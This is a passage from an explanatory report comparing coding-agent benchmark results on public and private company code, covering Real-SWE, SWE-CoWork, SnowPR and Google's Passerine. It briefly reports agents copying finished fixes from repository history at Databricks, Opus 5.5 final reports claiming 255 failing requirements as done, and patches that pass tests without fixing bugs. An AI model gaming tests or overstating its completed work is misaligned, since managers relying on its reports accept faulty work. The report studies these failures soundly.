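The average drop across all 16 was only about two points. The drop was statistically significant in six, and the largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of that largest drop. The ranking of the models changed with the harness and the benchmark, so no model was consistently the most robust.

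These results suggest that awkward code alone doesn't explain SchrodingerRepo's larger drops. They are also consistent with the small effects of reordering and rewriting code in SchrodingerRepo. But the changes in *A Jagged Frontier* affected a median of only 7% to 8% of the lines, while SchrodingerRepo renames things throughout a project. Mahmud and colleagues also used different models and far fewer tasks.

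Some agents noticed the changes. On one task, an agent running the MiniMax M2.5 model checked the commit history, found the changes in the latest commit and undid them before fixing the bug. Mahmud and colleagues had already limited the number of decoys because agents kept resetting repositories that contained too many.

One result is hard to explain by memorisation. In the OpenCode harness, the average drop was 3.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI found much more recall on SWE-bench Verified. Agents can evidently be sensitive to the form of code for reasons other than memorisation.

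*When Names Disappear* (2025) finds signs of both memory and a more general reliance on names. In its experiments, models had to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names the programmer chose, yet replacing those names generally lowered accuracy. In a separate check, models given familiar programs with new inputs occasionally answered with the output from the original dataset. Those answers suggest memory, but names can also help a model understand programs it has not memorised.

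### A larger fall in vulnerability analysis

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops on a different kind of task, in which agents had to find and demonstrate a known security flaw in a C or C++ project. To test whether rewriting code could slow down attackers, the researchers made changes that imitated ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated code into a shared function.

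GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code and an average of 36.8% on the rewritten code. Across six pairings of model and harness, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

Renaming identifiers lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 23.3%, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to confusing replacement names. When the agent was told which change the researchers had made and could tidy up the code first, it recovered an average of 25.9 points, much of what it had lost to artificial changes like this one. The low score is therefore stronger evidence of the effect of misleading names than of unfamiliar ones.

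The ordinary maintenance changes don't obviously make code worse, and the same tidying recovered only 3.5 points on them. Memory of the original code could explain why agents did worse after these changes, but so could the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in Codex on the original code. They also found that the agent's success can change between neighbouring commits with the same flaw and nearly the same code. Selecting versions on which the agent happened to do well will make most other versions look harder.

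On four tasks, the researchers made some of the changes in the opposite direction, for example by copying shared code back to each place that used it. Success fell from 50.0% to between 0% and 33.3%, depending on the change. Changing the original code in either direction seems to lower success, which could mean that the agent remembers the original or that the researchers picked originals that suited it.

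The results are also a poor guide to which models cope best, because each model ran in only one harness. The two models run in Codex lost an average of 40.7% of their success and the three run in Claude Code lost 34.0%, but the difference could come from either the models or the harnesses. This doesn't affect the drop measured for each model, which used the same harness on both versions.

The number of tasks is uncertain too. The appendix describes a selection of 186 tasks, but its table of code changes lists only 17 or 18 samples for each kind of change. If the scores come from so few programs, a different selection could show quite different drops in performance.

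### Practice on public repositories

A model can also benefit from public code without remembering any of it. Developers now train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task in a working copy of a repository and gets a reward if its change passes the tests. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the steps from successful attempts. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes several such projects, including Qwen3-Coder, whose training used 20,000 environments in parallel.

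Practice on public projects could widen the gap between public and private code if the skills agents learn are specific to those projects. An agent that has fixed thousands of bugs in Python packages may have learned where such projects usually keep their tests, how to run them and how much a typical fix changes. Those habits may be less useful on a company's codebase with its own build tools and few tests. Rewriting a public repository wouldn't reveal this effect, because a rewritten Django still has Django's tests and tools. The drops SchrodingerRepo reports therefore probably leave out most of what agents gain from practice.

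Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to newer tasks. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, and 7,249 tasks from public Python repositories. They removed tasks that had unreliable tests or required an agent to guess particular names.

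The untrained model often wrote commands in the wrong format, so Golubev and colleagues first had it attempt every task ten times and trained it on its successful attempts, leaving out the badly formatted steps. They then began reinforcement learning, again with ten attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. They compared each attempt with the average of its group of ten, so a task that the agent always solved or always failed did not contribute to its training. In the second stage, the agent worked on harder tasks and was allowed twice as many turns.

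The table shows the model's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from May and June 2025, which were kept out of training.

| Stage of training | SWE-bench Verified | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After training on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
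| After the second stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement carried over to the newer tasks. The model gained 27.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 20.5 on the May tasks and 17.1 on the June tasks. Some of the gain came from learning to use the harness, which should also help on private code.

The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but brought no clear gain on the newer tasks. The model might be starting to learn skills that mainly suit the older benchmark, but each monthly set seems to have only about 40 tasks, judging by the published percentages. The newer tasks may also be harder. DeepSeek-V3, which didn't go through this training, scored 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 36.8% on the May tasks and 31.5% on the June tasks, almost the same pattern as the trained model.

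Golubev and colleagues separated training and test tasks by date but don't say whether they also separated them by repository. The agent may have practised on older issues from the same projects it was later tested on. The experiment therefore shows that practice helps with new tasks, but not how much it helps in a repository the agent has never worked on.

PriCoder's gains didn't carry over from one library to another, although the models it trained learned from written examples rather than test results. To find out how far an agent's training carries over, researchers would have to train it on one group of public repositories, then test it on tasks of similar difficulty from a different group and from company code.

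## Real-SWE: ten tasks from licensed company codebases

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built on unpublished production code licensed from companies, which rewritten public repositories can only imitate. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs.

The same model resolved 99.1% of the repaired public tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 60 points more than on Real-SWE. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of private code, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks and no matching public set, and its tasks combine unfamiliar code with brief instructions and several connected services. Agents finish an even smaller share of tasks in SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that uses open-source code but requires them to collect the requirements from simulated colleagues.

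### Company code and the services around it

The codebases include an events app with more than 200,000 users, a consumer finance platform that handles bank statements, and several sales platforms. Specific Labs calls them enterprise codebases, but some sound more like the startup code in SWE-bench Pro.

An agent gets a short instruction and has to find the details in the code and the surrounding tools. Depending on the task, these include databases, an imitation of Amazon's cloud, or workplace software such as Slack, email and the project tracker Linear. SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks, by contrast, come with a written list of requirements.

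Seven of the eight models ran in their own developer's harness, while GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran in Claude Code. This setup is close to how companies use these products, but most of the scores are therefore for whole products and not just models.

Specific Labs licenses company code and builds tests from it, so it has an interest in showing that such code makes a better test than public projects or invented tasks. It argues that tasks written by experts or generated by models, however well designed, are not the ones that company engineers face. Outsiders also can't easily check the results, because the code is private. An audit like the one OpenAI did of SWE-bench Pro would need Specific Labs' cooperation.

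### The billing task

One of the published instructions concerns a TypeScript billing service. According to the instruction, billing reopens on Monday and "every invoice this service issues is coming out untaxed". The agent has to make the service charge the right tax. It can use two simulated versions of TaxJar, a commercial service that calculates sales tax, and a ledger in an InfluxDB database.

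The instruction is a single paragraph, but it contains at least eight requirements. It doesn't name any file, function or database field in the billing service. The right-hand column lists details the instruction doesn't specify.

| What the instruction states | What the agent still has to find out |
|---|---|
| Each business sets its own rate, has TaxJar work out the tax for the buyer's location, or collects no tax | Where the service stores this choice |
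| A customer with an exemption never pays tax | How the service records exemptions |
| A request to TaxJar needs both addresses, the priced lines and the product category | Where each item is stored, and the format TaxJar expects |
| The request goes to TaxJar's sandbox or production version, depending on the account | What marks an account as one or the other |
| If TaxJar refuses an address, the service must report it and still issue the invoice | How the service reports errors, and what tax to put on that invoice |
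| The invoice shows the rate, the tax and the gross amount | Which fields hold them, and how the company rounds |
| After the customer settles an invoice, the service files the sale with TaxJar under the invoice's number | Which event counts as settlement |
| Invoices between European parties show both VAT registrations | Which countries count as European, and where the numbers are stored |

The model may already know parts of this task well, because TaxJar has public documentation and the billing service uses NestJS, a popular open-source framework. The company's own rules, such as how an exemption interacts with each business's tax settings, are harder. An agent could write good TypeScript and call TaxJar correctly but still tax a customer who should be exempt.

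A program called the verifier checks the result. Specific Labs says every requirement it checks must be either stated in the instruction or reasonably discoverable, though what counts as "reasonably discoverable" is a matter of judgement. Simulated services let the verifier check behaviour that ordinary unit tests may miss, such as whether a request that should have gone to TaxJar's sandbox went to the production version instead.

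Each run either passes or fails, so an agent that meets most requirements can still score low. If an agent met each of the eight requirements 89% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all eight in 39% of runs (0.89⁸ ≈ 0.39), which is about Fable 5.1's score on the whole benchmark.

A benchmark by Stripe, the payments company, shows a similar difference between partly and fully correct work. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that agents building payment integrations scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

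### What 38.8% means in runs

Eight configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, attempted each of the ten tasks eight times. That made 80 runs per configuration and 640 in total. Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 of its 80 runs. The run counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Harness | Runs passed, out of 80 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
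| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Across all eight, 172 of the 640 runs (27%) passed. Only two pairs of models ran in the same harness. Fable 5.1 passed eight more runs than GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra passed 14 more than GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

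Each task accounts for ten percentage points of a model's score, so one unusual task can change the ranking. Fable 5.1's four-run lead over GPT-6 Astra could come from a single task that Fable 5.1 solved six times and Astra twice. Its 18-run lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because it must come from at least three tasks. If a faulty test made one task impossible to pass, no agent could score above 90%, and three such tasks would lower the limit to 70%.

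Very different agents can also get the same overall score. An agent with 31 passes might solve three tasks every time and a fourth almost every time, or solve each of the ten about three times in eight. A company could trust the first agent with certain kinds of work but would have to check everything the second did.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which ran each task five times, found a difference of this kind between two leading models. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra.

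### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Repeating a task shows how reliably an agent solves that task, but not how it would do on a different one. If an agent never finds the right tax setting in one company's billing service, a hundred more runs will only confirm that it fails that task.

The margin of error for a score therefore has two parts. With *n* tasks, *r* runs of each task, and variances written as fractions:

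margin = 1.96 × √( B/n + W/(n × r) )

B is the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the W term, while more tasks shrink both terms. For a score of 38.8%, B and W add up to about 0.237.

If Fable 5.1's true success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, which is plausible for tasks this varied, the margins would be roughly as follows.

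| Design | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 run each | ± 30 |
| 10 tasks, 8 runs each (Real-SWE) | ± 20 |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | ± 19 |
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | ± 11 |

Eight runs per task are clearly better than one, but more than eight would help little. Spreading the same 80 runs over 80 tasks would have nearly halved the margin. These figures are approximate because the formula works poorly with as few as ten tasks and some tasks may come from the same codebase.

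How much a model's success rate varies between tasks is often unknown, but the margin of error can still be calculated for the two extremes. *sudo L7* (2026) does this for a benchmark with 60 tasks and three attempts at each. At a score of 50%, the margin is about 7.3 points if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 12.7 points if its attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail. The same calculation for Fable 5.1's score on Real-SWE gives margins of 11 and 30 points.

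Specific Labs publishes 95% intervals with its scores. If these treat the 80 runs as independent, they are too narrow for conclusions about company code in general. A score can be stable across repeats and still depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of any model, varying by 0.4 points between repeats, although its results on individual tasks varied the most.

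### A low score is not a measured drop

Real-SWE provides only private scores, so calculating a public-private gap requires a public score from another benchmark. Using SWE-bench Pro V2 gives a gap of 60 points for Fable 5.1, 63 for GPT-6 Astra and 79 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But V2's task descriptions state what the tests require, and models did much worse on the original public tasks without that kind of help.

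Specific Labs says its tasks differ from others in the code they use and in how specific the instructions are. Real-SWE changes both at once, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributes. Having to work across several services also makes the tasks harder, and would do so in public code too. An open-source invoicing program with the same eight tax rules, the same short instruction and a simulated TaxJar might be just as hard.

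*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) takes public tasks from several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, and has the agent work with a simulated user who must also accept the result. Fable 5.1 passes 39% of the 100 tasks, almost the same as on Real-SWE, and the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, passes 48%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because runs that ended in an evaluation error count as failures. The match between Fable 5.1's two scores is probably a coincidence, but it shows that an agent can score below 40% on public code too.

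DeepSWE may be the nearest public counterpart to Real-SWE, since Specific Labs considers its own instructions about as underspecified as DeepSWE's. DeepSWE uses 91 open-source repositories, according to Geeky Gadgets' *DeepSWE AI Coding Model Benchmark Finally Solves AI Training Data Contamination*. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch and never submitted to the projects, and that its verifiers check what the program does, not how the agent wrote it.

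Even so, Real-SWE and DeepSWE scores are not directly comparable. All current DeepSWE runs use mini-swe-agent, while Real-SWE uses native harnesses and adds business services. The choice of tasks can also change scores greatly. In *PersonaCodeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 65.4% of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro and none of those from DeepSWE, though both sets use public code. Pass rates are higher on SnowPR, another benchmark built on company code, so company code doesn't guarantee low scores.

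A proper comparison would need public tasks with equally brief instructions, similar services and the same harnesses, and many more tasks overall. If the spread between tasks is 30 points in both sets, then with ten tasks per set and eight runs per task, the gap would have a margin of error of about 29 points. Reducing that margin to ten points would take more than 80 tasks in each set.

### A simulated company around open-source code

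Instructions inside a company are often short because colleagues already know the background. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether agents can collect that knowledge. It has 101 assignments in 101 repositories, and each assignment places the agent in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues who know different things.

SWE-CoWork's repositories are public, open-source projects (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*; Lordwind, 2026, *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач*). Models may therefore have trained on the code, but the requirements are spread across simulated colleagues and workplace records. This makes SWE-CoWork useful for studying missing context without the added difficulty of private code.

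An assignment starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. The agent also has a project board, documents and their earlier versions, old chats and past code reviews. Important requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to ask questions, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and report what it has done.

An assignment counts as complete only if all its hidden tests pass, including the fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour. Cornelißen gives these results for the three best of the eleven models:

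| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

No other model completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

Completion rates are also low because the tasks are large. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of production code across 60 files, while the average SWE-bench Pro solution changes 107 lines across about four files. Even an agent with all the information it needs has many chances to make a mistake in a change that large.

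### How much the missing information costs

To separate missing information from other difficulties, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Xuan reports that the share of fail-to-pass tests the models passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but that they completed no more assignments.

Giving GPT-6 Astra the requirements raised its test pass rate from 63% to 79%, eliminating a little over two fifths of its failures. Seed Evolving had been failing 61% of the tests, and having the requirements eliminated about a quarter of those failures. These figures may slightly overstate the value of the information itself, because an agent that doesn't have to question colleagues also has more time to write and test code.

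The number of completed assignments is a poor measure of progress on work this large, so the unchanged count isn't enough to support Lordwind's conclusion that the agents understand the task but can't do it. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and an agent has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. Raising that chance from 63% to 79% would raise its chance of completing the assignment from 0.01% to 0.9%. Over 101 such assignments, that would add less than one completion on average. The few assignments that agents complete are probably much easier than the rest.

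A close study of Opus 5.5's runs also suggests that missing information explains less than half of the failures. Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% failed even though Opus had the relevant information, so missing information can account for at most 44% of them. This is close to the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which came from a different method.

On average, 93% of Opus's first questions about items on the project board went to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it often failed to follow up. According to Cornelißen, on 450 occasions colleagues asked it to wait, and in 153 of those cases it never asked again. It also ended 49 runs with work still open.

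Opus's final reports were also unreliable. They listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of those failed their tests. A manager who relied on the reports would have accepted faulty work on nearly a third of the requirements listed. The reports would still be unreliable even if every ticket were complete.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the simulated colleagues, who may be easier or harder to work with than real ones. A real colleague might mention an important rule without being asked, or might not know the rule exists. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour for the detailed analysis and may have misclassified some of it, but this doesn't affect the test results.

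SWE-CoWork shows that scattered requirements lower scores even on public code, so their effect is separate from that of unfamiliar code. They can still contribute to the drop that companies see, because companies often settle details in conversation that open-source projects discuss in writing. A company can estimate this effect on its own code by running the same agent twice on a set of past tickets, once with the original wording and once with every requirement written out.

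## SnowPR and other tests that companies run on their own code

Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three tries on SnowPR, a benchmark that Snowflake built in 2026 from its own private code. The best agent on Real-SWE succeeded in only 38.8% of its runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SnowPR's counts a task as solved if any of the three tries succeeded, while Real-SWE's is the share of all runs that succeeded. Even so, the two results make it hard to believe that agents fail on company code simply because it is private.

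Snowflake, a cloud data company, is one of several companies that now test coding agents on changes their own engineers have already made. These companies have plenty of past changes to use and staff who know the code. But they choose tasks by their own rules and rarely run the same agents on comparable tasks from public code, so their results are more useful for learning what makes a task hard than for measuring how agents' performance differs between public and private code.

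### From 13,965 changes to 65 tasks

All but three of the tasks come from Snowflake's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many products. It has 63,000 source files and 17 million lines of code, not counting tests, mostly in Java and C++. The other three tasks come from a separate repository of developer tools written in Go. As in SWE-bench Pro, each task starts from the code as it was before a real change, and the hidden tests are those that shipped with the change.

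Most changes make poor tasks. Some are mechanical edits across many files, and others come with tests that check the code's structure instead of its behaviour. In its largest search, Snowflake started with the 13,965 changes its engineers had merged in one month. Simple rules cut these to 4,218 that changed Java source code and added at least one test of new behaviour. A language model then scored each change for how much reasoning it required and how well tests could grade it. AI agents inspected 384 of the top-ranked changes and approved 84, and people reviewed every task built from those. Smaller searches supplied the remaining tasks, including one that covered changes to the C++ engine that executes queries.

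Models were poor at predicting how hard a task was. In a later round, a model's predicted pass rates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the measured rates over 51 tasks. Snowflake had labelled 43 of the 65 tasks as hard before any agent tried them, mostly because they came from the search for hard changes. That label therefore probably means little.

Each new task needs at least one test of the new behaviour and ten that check existing behaviour. The whole benchmark has 676 tests of new behaviour and 2,890 of existing behaviour. Snowflake accepts a task only if the real change passes the tests and an empty change fails. The task must also pass an adversarial review and eleven automatic checks, one of which confirms that the description names every new class or method that the hidden tests use.

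Snowflake ends the commit history just before the original change. Databricks, another data company, learned from its own tests why this matters. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that a few of their early scores looked too good to be true. They read through the agents' runs and found that the finished change was still in the repository's history, where any agent with a command line could retrieve it. Agents can evidently copy fixes on private code too, so the team now cuts the working copy off from the repository during each run.

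### What three tries do to a score

Opus 5 solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three tries, which gives a pass@3 of 95.4%. Its pass@1 across the 195 trials could be anywhere from 32%, if it solved each of those 62 tasks only once, to 95%, if it solved them every time.

A simple model narrows this range. If every task is equally hard and each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

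pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

If every task were equally difficult, a pass@3 of 95.4% would correspond to a pass@1 of about 64%. Uneven difficulty can only raise that estimate, because extra tries don't help on tasks that the agent always solves or always fails. The pass@1 is therefore most likely between 64% and 95%. Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, so its score on SnowPR could be anywhere from 4 to 35 points lower, even before allowing for differences between the two sets of tasks.

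A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care more about how many tasks it completes on every attempt than about its average success rate. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* describes a separate, open-source benchmark on which Opus 5 passed 73.8% of single attempts but passed all three attempts on only 64.1% of the tasks.

### Cost, and an agent that Snowflake sells

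The best result of any agent on SnowPR, 62 solved tasks, came from Snowflake's own harness, Cortex Code (CoCo), which the company markets to its customers. The winning version, called REM mode, is so far only for internal use. It gives the model a single tool, an interactive programming session in which file, shell, search and database operations are ordinary Python functions. This lets the model combine many operations in one short program.

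Opus 5 passed about the same share of trials in REM mode as in Cortex Code's simpler code mode, Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor, but REM mode cost the least. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, passed more trials in REM mode than in Claude Code, and its REM mode runs cost $0.24 a trial. The Opus 5 runs presumably cost at least four times as much, because no agent in Snowflake's main comparison cost between $0.35 and $1 a trial.

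These comparisons favour Snowflake, even if it reports them honestly, because it also uses SnowPR to develop its own harness. Its engineers can see which tasks fail and adjust the harness, which Anthropic and Cursor could not do. Snowflake would have this advantage even if no model had trained on SnowPR's code. Cortex Code also came first on the data-engineering benchmark, four points ahead of Claude Code on Opus 5 at about a quarter of the cost.

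The near-tie in pass rates is more convincing because it goes against Snowflake's commercial interest. Gaba and colleagues found a similar result at Databricks when they ran models in Claude Code or Codex and again in Pi, a minimal harness. Quality stayed the same, but the cost per task sometimes differed by more than a factor of two, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text on each turn.

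A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. On Databricks' tasks, Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet cost $2.09 a task and resolved 81% of them, while Opus cost $1.94 and resolved 87%. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 tied with Opus on tasks resolved and cost $1.28 a task. Databricks has a stake in these results because it sells software for switching between models, and the article recommends using several.

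### Builds, distant tests and databases

On SnowPR, agents passed 55% of trials for changes that span Java and C++, and 80% for changes in Java alone. All of this code is private, so memorisation can't explain the gap. Snowflake attributes the difficulty to features of its monorepo.

That comparison may rest on as few as two tasks. Snowflake's breakdown by product area shows only two that cross from Java to C++, though some of the eight tasks on the C++ engine may do so as well. If there are only two, the 55% could be the average of one task that passes at the usual 80% and another that passes at 30%. Unfamiliar names could also have lowered the pass rate, as they may have done in Microsoft's C++.

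Still, the monorepo has several features that would slow an agent down whatever its model had seen in training:

- Java and C++ share one build system, Bazel, which works out what needs compiling after each change. A C++ task requires about 21,700 build steps before the agent even starts, and 32 GB of memory.
- In 33 tasks, the graded test is in a shared test folder and the code to change is in a separate module. An agent that looks for tests next to the code will not find it.
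- In 39 tasks, the graded tests start their own copy of FoundationDB, the database that holds Snowflake's metadata. Some check which version of a table a query may see while other transactions are finishing, so the agent has to reason about timing as well as code.
- In 34 tasks, the reference solution touches two or more modules.

An open-source database with the same design would be just as awkward. These features are less common in public benchmarks, whose projects are much smaller. Snowflake's monorepo has 21 times as many source files as the average repository in SWE-bench. It is not unusually large for a company, since *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-review agents, includes two private monorepos that average more than 100,000 source files.

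The features also tend to occur together. A change that crosses languages probably also crosses modules and needs a longer build, so readers can't tell from the pass rates alone which of these matters most. Snowflake could find out by rerunning the same tasks with a faster build, or by telling the agent where the relevant tests are.

### Why agents did well on such a large codebase

The reference solutions in SnowPR change 262 lines on average, more than twice as many as in SWE-bench Pro, although solutions in both touch about four files. High scores are surprising for changes of this size in a 17-million-line codebase.

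Newer models explain part of the difference in scores. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's startup code nearly tripled in about a year, and Opus 5 was released after every model on that leaderboard.

Snowflake also chose tasks that tests could grade fairly, using a model to reject changes whose tests demanded exact wording or required more than a task description could specify. OpenAI found many such faults among the roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks that it counted as broken. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that resolves 80% of the sound tasks would score 56%, and removing the broken tasks would raise its score by 24 points.

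The same selection removes some real difficulty, though. Engineers often work on changes that nobody has explained well, and Snowflake says that its own changes rarely come with a written explanation. The benchmark's descriptions supply the missing explanations, including the names of new classes and methods. Databricks' rules also remove some difficulty. Gaba and colleagues used only changes that were confined to a few modules, written by people and well tested. They rewrote unclear task descriptions and overly strict tests, although they also removed explanations of the solution so that the tasks wouldn't be too easy. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) advises engineers to look at the size of the changes and the hints in the descriptions before interpreting a resolve rate, which seems especially sensible for benchmarks like these.

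Finally, SnowPR's agents had the instructions and skills that Snowflake keeps for agents in its repository. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with tools, that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. These could supply some of what a model can't learn from public code, such as how to run one test among thousands or which internal library to use for logins.

Fullscript, a health-care company, tested how skills affect coding agents' performance. It made 23 coding tasks from the history of a service that interprets patients' lab results, and ran three Claude models on them with two skill packs. Superpowers is an open-source pack, and thermo-nuclear is a strict guide to reviewing code quality. The table shows how many of the 23 tasks each model resolved.

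| Model | No added skills | Superpowers | Thermo-nuclear | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

The gains are small, and each model had only one run per task, so a gain of two tasks could easily be luck. In Fullscript's other experiments, which used its full set of 36 tasks, including code review and planning, Sonnet in Claude Code resolved 22 tasks in one round, 24 in another and 18 in a third, with somewhat different set-ups.

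The experiment also did not measure how much Fullscript's own repository instructions affect scores, which is the more interesting question for private code. Both packs contain general programming advice, and every agent had the repository instructions from the start. The results on Salesforce's AgentScript language suggest that such instructions could raise or lower scores substantially, depending on how they are written.

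### Bug reports from people and from machines

Google ran an early test of this kind with a much weaker model. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 178 bugs from the company's internal tracker. People reported 78 of them, and automated tools reported the other 100. Half the automated reports came from sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as reading memory it shouldn't. The other half came from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order they run in.

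The agent, Passerine, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and had commands to view a file, search the code, edit, run tests and finish. It made 20 attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. Rondon and colleagues counted a patch as plausible if it passed the tests for the bug, and as valid if they judged it equivalent in meaning to the developers' fix. The table shows the bugs for which at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded.

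| Source of the report | Bugs | Some patch passed the tests | Some patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |

These figures are higher than pass@1 scores would be because they count a bug as fixed if any of 20 attempts succeeds. An agent with a 1.5% chance of fixing each bug on a single attempt would fix about 26% of them at least once in 20 attempts. A developer would also have to find the correct patch among the incorrect ones.

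The machine reports include commands to reproduce the fault, and Passerine often began by running them. With human reports, it spent its first steps searching. In its failed attempts, Passerine edited the right file for 53.8% of the machine-reported bugs but only 3.5% of the human-reported ones. In two thirds of its failed attempts on human-reported bugs, it never ran a test. In one run it tried to print a question asking for more context, but no one was available to answer.

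Rondon and colleagues conclude that richer bug reports would help agents, and they suggest prompting people to include steps that reproduce the fault. That seems right, but the human-reported bugs were also harder because they needed larger, more scattered fixes, while the machine-reported bugs resembled those in a popular subset of SWE-bench. Testing agents on the same human reports with reproduction steps added would show how much those steps help.

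The team also compared 2,000 internal bug fixes with SWE-bench. Only 18% of Google's bug reports contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench, so Google's reports give an agent fewer names to search for. Google's fixes touched up to twice as many files, and only about 40% changed fewer than 100 lines, while nearly all SWE-bench fixes did. The size figures need some caution, because the paper elsewhere gives 150 lines as the 90th percentile for internal bug fixes. The two samples must differ, or perhaps one count includes test code.

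None of these tests measures whether agents do worse on private code than on public code. Rondon and colleagues didn't run Passerine on SWE-bench and explicitly make no claim about how it would do there.

### Patches that pass and patches that are correct

Most of the patches that passed the test for a test-order bug didn't fix the bug properly. Of the 34 such bugs with at least one passing patch, 22 had no correct patch. The test ran the cases only in the order known to fail, so a patch could pass by making that order work without removing the underlying dependence on order. The hidden tests for human-reported bugs were stricter, but 6 of the 20 bugs with a passing patch still had no correct one.

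The problem also occurs outside Google and in public code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three public projects to review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and concluded that many patches that pass the tests would not be merged. Test-based scores on company code, including SnowPR's, may therefore overstate how much finished work an agent delivers.

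Automated review catches only some of these mistakes. DoorDash tested its code-review agents on 105 internal cases and weighted each known problem by its severity. The two-model system it uses in production found 53.6% of the weighted total, and a single GPT-5.5 model found 30.7%.

Fullscript records whether a task is resolved and also gives partial credit for useful work. Any breach of clinical safety reduces that credit to zero, even if all the tests pass.

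### One model, three companies

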